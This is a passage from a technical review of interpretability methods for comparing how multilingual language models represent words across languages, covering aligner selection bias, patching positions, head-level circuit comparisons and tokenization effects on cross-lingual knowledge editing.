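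The choice of tool can matter even more for languages with little training text. *TransAlign* (2025) builds an aligner from a translation model and tests it by using word links to transfer labels between languages. Before the aligners were fine-tuned, the average score over 18 African languages was 65.8 with awesome-align and 73.1 with the new aligner. For Xhosa, the scores were 50.0 and 73.4.

### When the aligner selects the evidence

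An aligner such as SimAlign links two words because a multilingual model represents them similarly. Using these links to test whether multilingual models represent translated words similarly therefore biases the test toward a positive answer.

Suppose a study has 100 pairs of translated words. In 50 of them the model's states are similar, and a patch succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 50 the states differ, and it succeeds 40% of the time. The true success rate is 65%. If the aligner finds 45 of the similar pairs and 15 of the others, the measured rate is

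$$\frac{45 \times 0.9 + 15 \times 0.4}{60} = 77.5\%$$

All 60 links are correct translations, so checking them by hand would reveal nothing wrong. The bias comes from the 40 missing pairs.

Real aligners miss enough links for this to matter. With mBERT, Argmax found 80% of the sure links for Czech, 69% for German and only 39% for Hindi. The Hindi pairs it found are probably those that mBERT represents most like English. The selection is therefore strongest for the language that is hardest to align, and a study using these links would underestimate how much Hindi differs from Czech. Wrong links bias the result in the opposite direction, so it is hard to tell which error is larger without further checks.

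The comparison is most circular when the aligner uses the model under study. If a researcher matches words by how similar their states are at layer 8 and then reports that matched words have similar states at layer 8, the result follows from the procedure. Even random vectors would show some of this effect, because a word's best match is always at least as similar to it as its average match. A shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled pairs weren't selected for similarity.

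Some researchers have used alignment quality as a measure of sharing. Jalili Sabet and colleagues mention earlier work that took mBERT's good alignments as evidence of its "language-neutrality". *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) compares multilingual encoders by their alignment error and finds that inner layers align words better than final ones. This is legitimate because the test includes all the hand-marked links. The problem arises when a study keeps only the links the model found.

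Using a different multilingual model for the alignment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the same words may be easy for two models trained on similar text. A statistical aligner doesn't depend on either model's vectors, but it is also biased. When eflomal aligned whole words, it did much worse on rare ones, so its links overrepresent common vocabulary. The most direct check is to patch all the linked words in sentences with hand-marked links, then compare the success rate for links the aligner found with the rate for links it missed. If the two rates are close, the aligner's selection has had little effect on the measured success rate.

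### Dictionaries, hand labels and templates

A bilingual dictionary can supply word pairs without using the model. A script looks up "France", finds フランス, and searches for that string in the Japanese prompt. This works well for country names, but it fails on inflected forms such as Finnish "Ranskan", because the dictionary lists "Ranska". It also can't choose between two occurrences of the same word. Using a dictionary is still a mild form of selection, because it favours words with direct translations, which a model may well represent more similarly across languages than other words.

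Hand labels don't depend on any model and can include difficult words, but they are slow to produce. The Hindi test set that Jalili Sabet and colleagues used has 90 sentences, compared with 2,500 for Czech. Annotators also need rules for words without a clear counterpart. For example, Romanian attaches its definite article to the noun, so annotators have to decide whether to link English "the" to that noun.

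When prompts are built from a template, the script that inserts the country can also record its position, which is then exact in every language, however many tokens the name has. A variant searches for a fixed string next to the country, such as the "is" that follows it in English. Experiments on capitals therefore don't need an aligner, and the difficulty of aligning Japanese text is not a reason to exclude Japanese. Natural text does need an aligner, because no script recorded where each word went.

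### What comes before the country

A template can be used to locate the country in each prompt, but the English activation at "Italy" may still contain information from "The capital of", whereas the country comes first in フランスの首都は. Patching from a suitable donor prompt can test whether this earlier context affects the answer.

Suppose a patch from "Italy" to フランス changes the Japanese answer from パリ (Paris) to ローマ (Rome). The English state may encode only the country, while the Japanese run gets the request for a capital from 首都 as usual. But the English state may also encode the request for a capital, or even the answer "Rome". Because the donor and recipient prompts are both about a country's capital, we would expect ローマ in every case.

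To tell them apart, the researcher needs a donor with the same country as the recipient but a different relation, such as "The language of France is". Copying the state at "France" to フランス leaves the country unchanged, so any shift in the answer from パリ towards フランス語 (the French language) must come from the words before "France".

| English donor | Japanese answer if the state carries only the country | If it also carries the relation |
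|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | パリ | パリ |
| The language of France is | パリ | shift towards フランス語 |
| The capital of Italy is | ローマ | ローマ |
| The language of Italy is | ローマ | shift towards イタリア語 (Italian) |

The first row is the baseline, because any English state may disturb a Japanese run and make パリ less likely. The effect of the relation is the difference between the first and second rows. The probability of フランス語 is a better measure than whether it becomes the top answer, because the Japanese prompt still contains 首都 ("capital") after the patched position, which may outweigh the copied relation. If フランス語 doesn't become more likely, copying the relation had no visible effect on this prompt, though the state may still contain it.

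Word order can also make patching seem to work better in one direction than in the other. In Japanese, the country comes before the word for "capital", so a state copied from the country's name into "The capital of France is" contains no information about the request for a capital. If the English run normally begins to look up the capital at "France", the patch interrupts the lookup, and a later token has to combine the country with "capital" instead. Patches from Japanese to English could then fail more often than patches from English to Japanese, even if both languages represented the country identically.

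Researchers can estimate the effect of word order using English alone. "France's capital is" puts the country first, as Japanese does. They can copy the activations at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is" into this prompt, and also from "Italy's capital is" into "The capital of France is". If patching success falls as much within English as it does between English and Japanese, word order is enough to explain the difference. Using "Italy's capital is" as the donor for the Japanese prompt would remove most of the word order mismatch.

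### Similarity between separately trained models

Zhou and colleagues used both an aligner and a template rule in their study of separately trained models from the Goldfish family. The main versions have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a separate vocabulary for each language, and were trained on about 1,000 MB of text. A check of the training data for the nine main languages found that at most 0.1% of lines in the non-English corpora were in English.

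The average CKA scores given earlier, for words and for whole sentences, cover four collections of translated sentences. SimAlign supplied the word pairs. The last two columns of the table add single language pairs from one collection, FLORES:

| Vectors compared | Average | Average after shuffling | English–French | English–Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned words | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
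| Sentences, plain mean | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Sentences, later tokens weighted more | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The individual FLORES scores in the appendix average somewhat higher than the figures in the main text (0.79 instead of 0.72 for the plain mean), but all of them are far above the shuffled scores.

The word score is also well above its shuffled baseline, so the models share more than the general content of a sentence. It is twelve times its baseline, while the sentence scores are between four and five times theirs. The lower word score therefore doesn't mean that the models agree less about words.

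The difference between French and Japanese is much larger for words than for sentences. The Japanese model may represent words less like the English model does. But SimAlign also had an error rate of 46.6% on Japanese, against 7.5% on French, in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, and each wrong link pairs two unrelated words. Differences in left context could also lower the word score, since these models process text from left to right. Averages over whole sentences are less sensitive to wrong links and differences in left context.

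Circular selection is less of a concern here than in a study of one multilingual model, because SimAlign doesn't use the Goldfish models' own states. But it still selects words that a jointly trained multilingual model represents similarly, and these may be words that any two models would treat similarly.

Similarity was lower between languages with more different grammar. The correlation between the position-weighted score and a measure of syntactic distance was −0.64. Position weighting may contribute to this, because the score gives the most weight to the end of the sentence, where languages with different word orders put different content.

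### Turning English states into German ones

CKA doesn't provide a way to convert one model's vectors into the other's, which a patch between models needs. The rotation $W$ that Zhou and colleagues fitted for this purpose (possibly with a reflection) is the one that brings the English vectors $X$ closest to the vectors $Y$ of their translations:

$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

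The condition $W^\top W = I$ preserves all lengths and angles within $X$. They used 80% of about 5,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages to find a rotation for every layer, and tested it on the rest. At the last layer, the rotated vector of a sentence was closest to that of its own translation in 88.7% of cases, compared with 0.2% without the rotation and 81.4% with a linear map that wasn't restricted to rotations.

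They fitted the rotation to vectors of whole sentences without using word links, so the aligner's selection can't have inflated the patching results. Patching is also a harder test of the rotation, because it applies the rotation to a single word in the middle of a prompt.

To find that word, they took the token immediately before a fixed marker in each language. In English the marker is evidently "is", and the token before it is the last subword of the country's name. Their Chinese prompt, X的首都是, ends with the verb 是, but the word before it is "capital" rather than the country. The marker therefore has to be 的 in Chinese and の in Japanese. They call it a verb marker and do not list the marker for each language.

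With 30 countries there are 870 ordered pairs of different countries for each target language. As before, a success means that the donor's capital became more likely. The target languages were French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese:

| State copied to the country | Success rate across the five languages | German |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same language | 76–98% | 98% |
| English, rotated | 66–85% | 85% |
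| Random vector with the same statistics | about 50% | about 50% |
| English, not rotated | clearly below 50% | below 50% |

So German was at the top of both ranges. The unrotated states did worse than random ones, presumably because they act as a consistent signal in the wrong coordinates. This seems to conflict with *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, which also used Goldfish models and reported that states copied without any learned conversion steered predictions in the expected direction.

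The definition of success is generous, since a patch counts even if it only raises the probability of Rome from 1% to 1.1% while Paris stays at 60%. This measure is therefore too weak to support the abstract's claim that patching "flips the prediction." The researchers used a stricter measure to rule out the unrestricted linear map, which often raised the original capital's probability more than the donor capital's. Comparing the two capitals would also be more informative for the rotation.

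They also tested six more relations between English and German, with the patch always starting at layer 2:

| Relation | Country pairs or other pairs | German donor | Rotated English donor | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
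| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The random baseline ranges from 5% to 64%, so a raw success rate means little without it. For continents, the 53.3% success rate is ten times the random rate. In the four relations with the most pairs, the rotated English state closes 58 to 64% of the gap between the random vector and the German donor. This is substantial transfer between models that share no training, though less than comparing 79.7% with 97.6% would suggest. The last two relations have too few pairs to show that English donors can beat German ones.

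The donor and recipient prompts used the same relation in all these tests, so the tests cannot show whether a copied English state contained "capital" as well as the country. This matters less for French, German and Spanish, whose prompts also put the word for "capital" before the country. In Japanese and Chinese, where that word comes after the country, a copied request for a capital could either help the transfer or interfere with it. The researchers could test this with a donor prompt about the same country's continent, a relation they had already used.

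## Comparing languages by role instead of position

A donor state from another language can add the information that the prompt asks for a capital, even though the recipient's own state never had that information at that point. Researchers avoid this if they patch only within each language and then compare where the effects occur.

The English prompt about a country's capital has five token positions and the Japanese one has four, so the positions can't be matched one to one. Researchers can instead label each span by its role, such as country, relation or answer cue, and compare the patching effects under each label. They then have to decide how to combine the effects of several tokens under one label, and what to do when the roles come in a different order.

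### From tokens to a schema

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for labelling spans by role. It uses only English prompts but addresses a similar problem. In a sentence like "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", replacing "war" with "Black Plague" shifts the positions of the later words.

Their aim was to find circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to perform one task. It consists of components, such as MLP blocks and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention block), and of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The procedure has five steps:

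1. The researcher writes a schema, which is an ordered list of roles that together cover the whole prompt, and assigns every token to a role. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the subject.
2. For each prompt, the researcher estimates how much every edge between two tokens matters.
3. The researcher adds up the scores of all token-level edges that connect the same two roles, and averages the totals over the prompts.
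4. Starting from the output at the last token, the researcher repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit so far.
5. To test the circuit, the researcher translates it back into the tokens of each prompt, disables all other edges, and checks whether the model still gives the same answer.

In the second step, Haklay and colleagues estimate the effect of an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$ as

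$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt and $z_u^{*}$ its output on an altered prompt. $M$ is the result of interest, usually the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ measures how quickly $M$ changes with the input of $v$. The estimate avoids a separate run for every edge, which matters because GPT-2 small has almost 600,000 edges on one of their tasks. The third step is then

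$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that connect the two roles.

They tested the procedure on GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B with three tasks: predicting a later year, naming the person who receives a gift, and resolving a pronoun. Circuits that distinguish positions reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer edges than circuits that don't. On the year task, where all prompts have the same length, they needed orders of magnitude fewer. Part of this difference is by definition, because a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one.

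The choice of roles also affected the circuits. When Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas, it put all four digits of the starting year under one role, and the smaller circuits became less faithful. Once Claude had information about which tokens influenced the model most, it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema does, and its schemas worked about as well as human ones.

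A schema requires the same roles in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues had to split the gift task into two data sets because some prompts begin "When Mary and John went to the store" and others swap the names. English and Japanese prompts about capitals also put the roles in different orders, so they can share labels but not a schema.

The difference in order also limits which edges a researcher can compare. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so an edge from "capital" to the country can exist in English, while in Japanese only the reverse edge can. A comparison of all edges would count this as a difference in mechanism even if the model processed both languages as similarly as word order allows. Researchers can still compare the edges to the final token from the country and from the relation, which exist in both languages, and the effects of patching each role as a whole.

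### Adding up the tokens of a span

Suppose patching the country name raises the probability of the donor's capital by 0.6 in English, where the name is one token. In Finnish the name has three tokens, and patching each of them alone raises the probability by 0.2. Whether the languages agree depends on how the researcher combines the three numbers:

| | Effects at the country's tokens | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
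|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Finnish | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By the sum, the country matters equally in both languages. By the mean or the maximum, it matters three times as much in English. (This mean averages effects after patching, whereas mean pooling averages states before copying them.)

Summing the effects of patching each token assumes that the tokens contribute independently. If the model can get the country from any one of the three tokens, patching each alone might raise the probability by 0.6, and the sum would be 1.8, which is impossible for a change in probability. If the model needs all three, patching each alone might do nothing, and the sum would be 0. In both cases, patching the whole name could have the same effect as in English.

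Patching all tokens of the name at once avoids having to choose one, because it gives a single effect for the role. This is easier within a language than between languages, since the researcher can choose a donor country whose Finnish name has the same number of tokens. It doesn't show which token carries the information, but that isn't needed for a comparison by role.

Effects with opposite signs also cancel when summed. If a component raises the right answer by 0.5 at one token and lowers it by 0.4 at the next, its total effect is only 0.1. Adding absolute values gives 0.9, but it also adds up noise. If random variation produces an absolute effect of 0.05 per token, a one-token name gets 0.05 from noise alone and a four-token name gets 0.2. Languages with more tokens per word would then seem to rely more on every role.

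Haklay and colleagues score an edge between two roles by summing the signed scores of the token-level edges between them. The number of terms can grow with the product of the two spans' lengths. An edge between a three-token role and a later four-token role combines up to twelve token-level edges, compared with one for two one-token roles. A comparison across languages should therefore check whether edges score high only because they connect long spans.

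### When only the heads are left

Many studies avoid these decisions by dropping positions. They give each attention head one score per language and compare the scores. Head 7 in layer 13 is the same head in English and Japanese, so this comparison needs no schema or position map.

Ignoring positions can also make different mechanisms look identical. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.4 at the country token and none at the final token in English, and the reverse in Japanese. The head may be collecting information about the name in English and helping to produce the answer in Japanese. Without positions, its score is 0.4 in both languages.

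Cancellation can cause the opposite error. Haklay and colleagues ranked edges in GPT-2 small on the gift task, once by absolute scores and once after letting positive and negative scores at different positions cancel. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% in a control that applied one method to different subsets of the data. Dropping positions can also favour an edge with small effects everywhere over one with a large effect at a single token. When they ranked edges by their largest effect at any position instead of the total, the top 1% changed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control. If these distortions affect different heads in English and Japanese, the languages will seem to share less than they do.

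### Verb endings in 29 languages

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of this kind, compares attention heads without reference to token positions. It examines how models choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks". Spanish changes the verb for nearly every person, English changes it only in the third person singular, and Swedish and Chinese don't change it.

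All prompts follow one pattern, translated into each language: "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", followed by the verb form. The donor and recipient have different pronouns. Gidi and colleagues tested four contrasts (I–you, I–he, we–they and he–they) in both directions. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the donor run into the recipient run.

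They began with 34 languages and six models from five families: BLOOM 7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. In languages that conjugate, they kept only verbs whose two forms differ in just the final token. They also removed prompts the model got wrong. A language stayed in the study for a given model if at least 50 prompts remained, and they patched 50 of these. This left 24 conjugating languages, four languages without conjugation in the tested contrasts (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish), and English.

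They scored each head in two ways. The first is how much the patch raises the logit (the model's score for a token before it computes probabilities) of the donor's final token $y_D$:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_{\text{patch}}^{(i)}[y_D] - L_R^{(i)}[y_D]\right)$$

Here $L_R$ are the logits of the unpatched recipient run. The second uses the gap between the donor's and the recipient's final tokens, $\Delta = L[y_D] - L[y_R]$, averaged over the prompts:

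$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}} - \Delta_R}{\Delta_D - \Delta_R + \epsilon}$$

It is 0 if the patch leaves the gap unchanged and 1 if it restores the donor run's gap. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In a made-up example, the recipient prompt ends in "Yo met", which should continue with "o" ("I put"), and the donor prompt ends in "Tú met", which should continue with "es" ("you put").

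| Run | Logit of "es" | Logit of "o" | $M_{\text{target}}$ | $M_{\text{pair}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unpatched | 4 | 7 | | |
| Donor | 8 | 3 | | |
| Head A patched | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Head B patched | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Head B raises both endings equally, so it doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher. The first score still doesn't distinguish head B from head A, while the second is zero for head B. But the second score requires two different endings, so Gidi and colleagues could use only the first for Swedish, Chinese and the other languages without conjugation.

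### How similar the heads were

Each language's scores form a grid of layers and heads. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values and correlated the grids of pairs of languages within the same model, contrast and direction. Using the second score, the mean correlation among conjugating languages was 0.59. Averaged over the two patching directions, it ranged from 0.51 for the we–they contrast to 0.66 for I–you.

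A correlation of 0.59 means that one language's grid accounts for about 35% of the variation in another's. How much sharing this indicates depends on how well two samples of 50 prompts from the same language would agree. A Spanish–Finnish correlation of 0.59 would suggest nearly identical heads if two Spanish samples correlated at 0.65, but a real difference if they correlated at 0.95. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for words of different frequency, using a subject–verb agreement task. Circuits for different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated samples within one band, so the differences between bands were mostly noise.

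When absolute values are used, a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another can get the same score in both. Gidi and colleagues used them deliberately because they wanted to compare where the important heads are. They chose this type of correlation partly because it separated strong from weak overlap most clearly, while rank correlation was noisier.

With the first score, pairs of conjugating languages were more similar than pairs in which only one language conjugates, in every model family. But similarity was also low among the languages without conjugation, which suggests another explanation. If Swedish uses "talar" ("speak") for every person, changing the pronoun may barely affect the verb's logit. The Swedish grid would then be mostly noise and would not correlate with other grids, including the Danish one. Comparing two halves of the Swedish data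 would show whether the grid has a stable pattern.

The result for English has the same ambiguity. In all six models, English was more similar to conjugating languages when a contrast involved the third person singular. The increase was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM 7B1. Gidi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the shared heads when English requires an ending. This is plausible, and differences between languages can't explain the increase because the comparison is within English. But contrasts such as I–you don't change the English verb, so their grids may again be noisier.

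Gidi and colleagues then looked at which tokens the 20 highest-scoring heads attended to just before the final token of the verb:

| Group of heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating languages, second score | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Conjugating languages, first score | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Languages without conjugation, first score | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

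The paper gives the shares for the pronoun and the rest of the template, and the infinitive's share is the remainder. The pattern makes sense because a Spanish model needs the pronoun to choose the verb ending, while a Chinese verb can be copied from earlier in the prompt. However, each share is a sum over a span, so it also depends on how many tokens the span has.

For heads that ranked in the top 20 in both of two languages, these three-part profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence of a shared function than it seems, because even the second and third rows of the table, which Gidi and colleagues present as a stark contrast, have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. Those figures aren't directly comparable with 0.93, since averages over many heads vary less than single heads, but the 0.93 still needs to be compared with the average similarity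 of randomly paired heads.

Similarity between languages tended to rise over eight training checkpoints of a smaller BLOOM model, which offers some support for real sharing. The tokenizer stays the same during training, so it can't have caused the rise on its own. However, the grids may also have become less noisy as the model learned the task.

### What the filter leaves out

The filter on verb forms solves the alignment problem within each pair of prompts, but it changes the sample. Gidi and colleagues illustrate it with four Spanish verbs. Dots mark the token boundaries:

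| Infinitive | I | You | Passes the filter | Token before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comer (eat) | como | comes | yes | the pronoun |
| meter (put) | met·o | met·es | yes | met |
| esconder (hide) | es·con·do | es·con·des | yes | con |
| conocer (know) | con·oz·co | con·oces | no | |

"Conocer" fails because its forms already differ in the second token and have different lengths. The verb is irregular in the first person, but the filter doesn't test for irregularity. A very common irregular verb can pass if the tokenizer stores both forms as whole words, and a regular verb can fail if the tokenizer splits its forms at different places.

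The filter favours verbs that give the model the same simple task of choosing one last token, given a pronoun and a fixed beginning. Verbs whose stem changes along with the ending drop out more often. If the model handles those verbs with heads specific to each language, the remaining sample will make the languages look more alike than they are. The behavioural filter biases the sample in the same direction, because it removes verbs that the model conjugates wrongly.

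Some endings can also rule out a verb. Turkish "geliyor" means "he is coming" and "geliyorum" means "I am coming". If the tokenizer splits off "um", the second form has an extra token and the verb can't be used. Hungarian "kér" ("he asks") and "kérek" ("I ask") have the same problem, as do English verbs whose "s" is a separate token. These languages can stay in the study, but which verbs can be used depends on which endings the tokenizer merges with the stem. Because each model has its own tokenizer, the verbs also differ between models.

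The last column of the table shows that the two verbs also differ in whether the final position already holds the information about person. With "comer", it does, because the model chooses the form directly after the pronoun. With "meter", the final position holds "met" in both prompts, so attention has to bring that information over from the pronoun. The two verbs therefore probably rely on different heads, even though both are Spanish. A language whose surviving verbs are mostly whole tokens may give different patching results from one whose verbs mostly split into stem and ending, even if the model handles grammar the same way in both.

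The filter compares verb forms, but pronouns can also differ in length. In the Urdu prompts, "he" is one word and "they" is two, so every later position shifts by at least one token. Counting from the end of the prompt corrects for this.

Five of the 34 languages (Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh) dropped out in every model. Grammar alone can't explain this, because Serbo-Croatian and Russian, close relatives of Slovenian and Ukrainian, both stayed in. The number of verbs in the source data, the tokenizers and the models' accuracy could all have contributed. The 24 conjugating languages were thus selected partly by how well these tokenizers and models handle them.

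A looser filter would keep more verbs. The forms of "conocer" share the token "con", so the two prompts differ only in the pronoun up to and including that token. The researcher could patch at that token and measure the choice between "oz" and "oces", the first tokens that differ. This mixes the change in the ending with the change in the stem, but it is a useful check on the strict filter. If the same heads matter for "conocer" as for "esconder", the strict filter hasn't distorted the result much.

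### Earlier comparisons with English

Earlier studies compared fewer languages and chose their words even more strictly. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish with Gemma 2B. They chose this model partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many whole non-English words. In their sentences, a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, and the model must continue with a singular or plural form such as "has" or "have". For Spanish, they built similar sentences and removed every word the tokenizer splits.

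When each word is one token and the sentences are similar, the columns of the two patching grids correspond closely. Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched the residual stream, attention blocks and MLP blocks at every position, but individual heads only at the last position. In both languages, information about the subject reached the last token at layer 13, mainly through head 7. Another head, in layer 17, worked against the correct form in both languages, which absolute values would have hidden.

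They also tested whether the signal from one language works in the other. The outputs of the layer 13 head for singular and plural subjects differ mostly along one direction. Adding the English direction to the head's output at the last token of a Spanish sentence changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Only the last tokens of the prompts had to be matched. In Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb form, but fully reversed it only for plural subjects.

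This transfer is stronger evidence than the overlap in Gidi and colleagues' grids, because it shows that both languages represent number in an interchangeable form. But it covers only two related languages and common words, because Spanish words that are single tokens in an English-centred vocabulary are probably the ones that appear most often in the model's training data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared English with Chinese. In their first task, which is like the gift task above, the model should complete "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used single-token names and translated 15 templates into Chinese. For 50 examples in each language, they recorded how often each head of BLOOM 560M contributed strongly, without regard to position. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese.

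Zhang and colleagues also compared the English task with the unrelated task of putting English verbs into the past tense. The correlation was still 0.48, probably because some heads are active in almost any task. Most of the 0.72 could therefore come from general-purpose heads. Gidi and colleagues measured patching effects instead of activity, so 0.48 isn't a baseline for their 0.59, but an unrelated task would be a useful control there too. For the task with names, Zhang and colleagues also checked what the individual heads do and found nearly the same steps in both languages.

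Zhang and colleagues' past-tense task shows how the choice of tokens can affect a difference between languages. The model, Qwen2 0.5B, completes "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked", while the Chinese verb stays the same. All 62 verbs are single tokens in both languages. Disabling the late MLP blocks reduced the share of English prompts for which the model ranked the right verb first, from 58% to 18%, while the Chinese share stayed near 25%. The researchers conclude that the model uses these blocks for the English past-tense ending.

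With single-token verbs, the model has to copy the verb and change its tense in the same step. If the tokenizer split "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the model would only copy the verb in the first step, as in Chinese, and would add the tense one position later. A researcher who measured only the first token might then find no difference between the languages.

Studies of factual recall can't restrict names so easily, so they compare tokens by their role. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* treats the first and last tokens of the subject separately, while *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* reports the subject's tokens together. Using only the first and last tokens can miss part of the effect if it is spread over the middle tokens of a long name. Reporting all the tokens together includes the middle ones, but the result then depends on how the tokens are combined.

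### Letting the output choose the position

In a translated sentence, it isn't obvious which position has the role that a researcher wants to study. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, let the model's predictions decide. They gave it five example translations, either all in the right target language or in a mixture of languages. They then fed it the correct translation of a new sentence token by token and chose the position where the two prompts led to the most different predictions:

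$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt with good examples, $\tilde c$ the one with mixed languages, and $y_{<i}$ the translation before token $i$. The position can differ for every sentence, but it always has the same role as the place where the examples matter most. A second version used examples with unrelated translations to find the heads that preserve meaning.

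They applied this to 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back. In each direction, fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect, and these were mostly the same heads across directions. The heads for the target language and the heads for meaning hardly overlapped. The method works for any number of tokens, although the token at the chosen position may be a whole word in French and a fragment of a character in a language that the tokenizer splits into bytes.

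To check the heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the averages to the residual stream at every generated token. When they added the averages from about 1% of the heads for language and 1% for meaning, the model translated about as well as with an explicit instruction, although the prompt didn't mention translation. An intervention at every generated token doesn't depend on which tokens correspond between languages, so it needs no position map.

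Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, avoided matching positions in a different way. They split the states of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B into features, directions that often correspond to a recognisable property such as "plural". For each of 23 languages, they added up the states of all tokens in a sentence and trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties from the total. Then they compared the features the classifiers relied on. Up to half of the most influential features for a property were the same across languages. Removing the features shared by at least two languages cut the accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these cut it to 64%.

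Adding up states has the same weakness as adding up effects, because a word with four tokens contributes four times as many states as a word with one. Training a separate classifier for each language can partly compensate for this.

They also changed single features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They applied the change only to the last token at each step, to keep the text from degenerating. Changing one feature was often enough to switch the tense, number or gender of the translation, but for some properties it wasn't. They had to tune the strength of the change for each property and language, often to values far above those that occur naturally, so a failure in one language may just mean the strength was wrong.

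## Telling a difference in mechanism from a difference in tokenization

A patch between two languages can fail because of how the tokenizer splits the words, even if the model handles the concept the same way in both. Tokens can also produce a false success, since many languages spell a name the same way. Both problems arise with every position map.

### Names that share their tokens

English and Catalan spell the name of the musician Toko Yasuda the same way. The prompts "Toko Yasuda plays the" and "Toko Yasuda toca el" therefore start with the same tokens, and because attention only reaches leftwards, the model computes the same states for the name in both. If a researcher copies the state at "Yasuda" from the English prompt into another Catalan prompt, the Catalan prompt about Yasuda would have supplied the same state. Even if the patch works perfectly, it can't show whether the model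 connects two different words for one thing, such as "France" and フランス.

Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, tested how much this overlap matters. They edited the weights of Åguila-7B, a model based on Falcon 7B, instead of patching its states. Their method, MEMIT, changes several MLP blocks to make the model give a new answer about a chosen subject. It relies on the state at the last token of the subject's name, so the results are relevant to word-final patching. They inserted 1,000 false facts in one language, such as Toko Yasuda playing the piano instead of the guitar, and tested the model in both languages.

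For each subject, they compared the set of English tokens $E$ with the set of Catalan tokens $C$ using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|E \cap C|}{|E \cup C|}$$

If the tokenizer split "France" into "Fran" and "ce", and Catalan "França" into "Fran" and "ça", the names would share one of three distinct tokens, so the index would be 0.33. The index is 1 when both names consist of the same tokens.

With an index of 1, the edits still had less effect in the other language, but mainly on how strongly the model preferred the new answer. With an index of 0.5 or less, the new answer also beat the true one clearly less often. Tamayo and colleagues show this comparison in a graph. Their figures for all subjects together are:

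| Language of the edit | Language of the test | New answer more probable than the true one (%) | Average lead of the new answer (percentage points) | New answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Catalan | 97.4 | 67.0 | 82.6 |
| Catalan | English | 88.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| English | English | 98.4 | 61.5 | 78.8 |
| English | Catalan | 88.9 | 40.9 | 57.7 |

When a Catalan edit is applied to English, the average lead of one answer over the other falls by more than half, but the edit seems to transfer almost completely if the researcher only checks which answer is more probable.

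At full overlap, the subject's tokens can't explain the loss, so it must come from other parts of the prompt or from the answer. Tokenization probably causes part of the additional loss at low overlap, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of names. People's names usually stay the same in Catalan, while names of countries and institutions often change, and the translation program may have mistranslated some of those.

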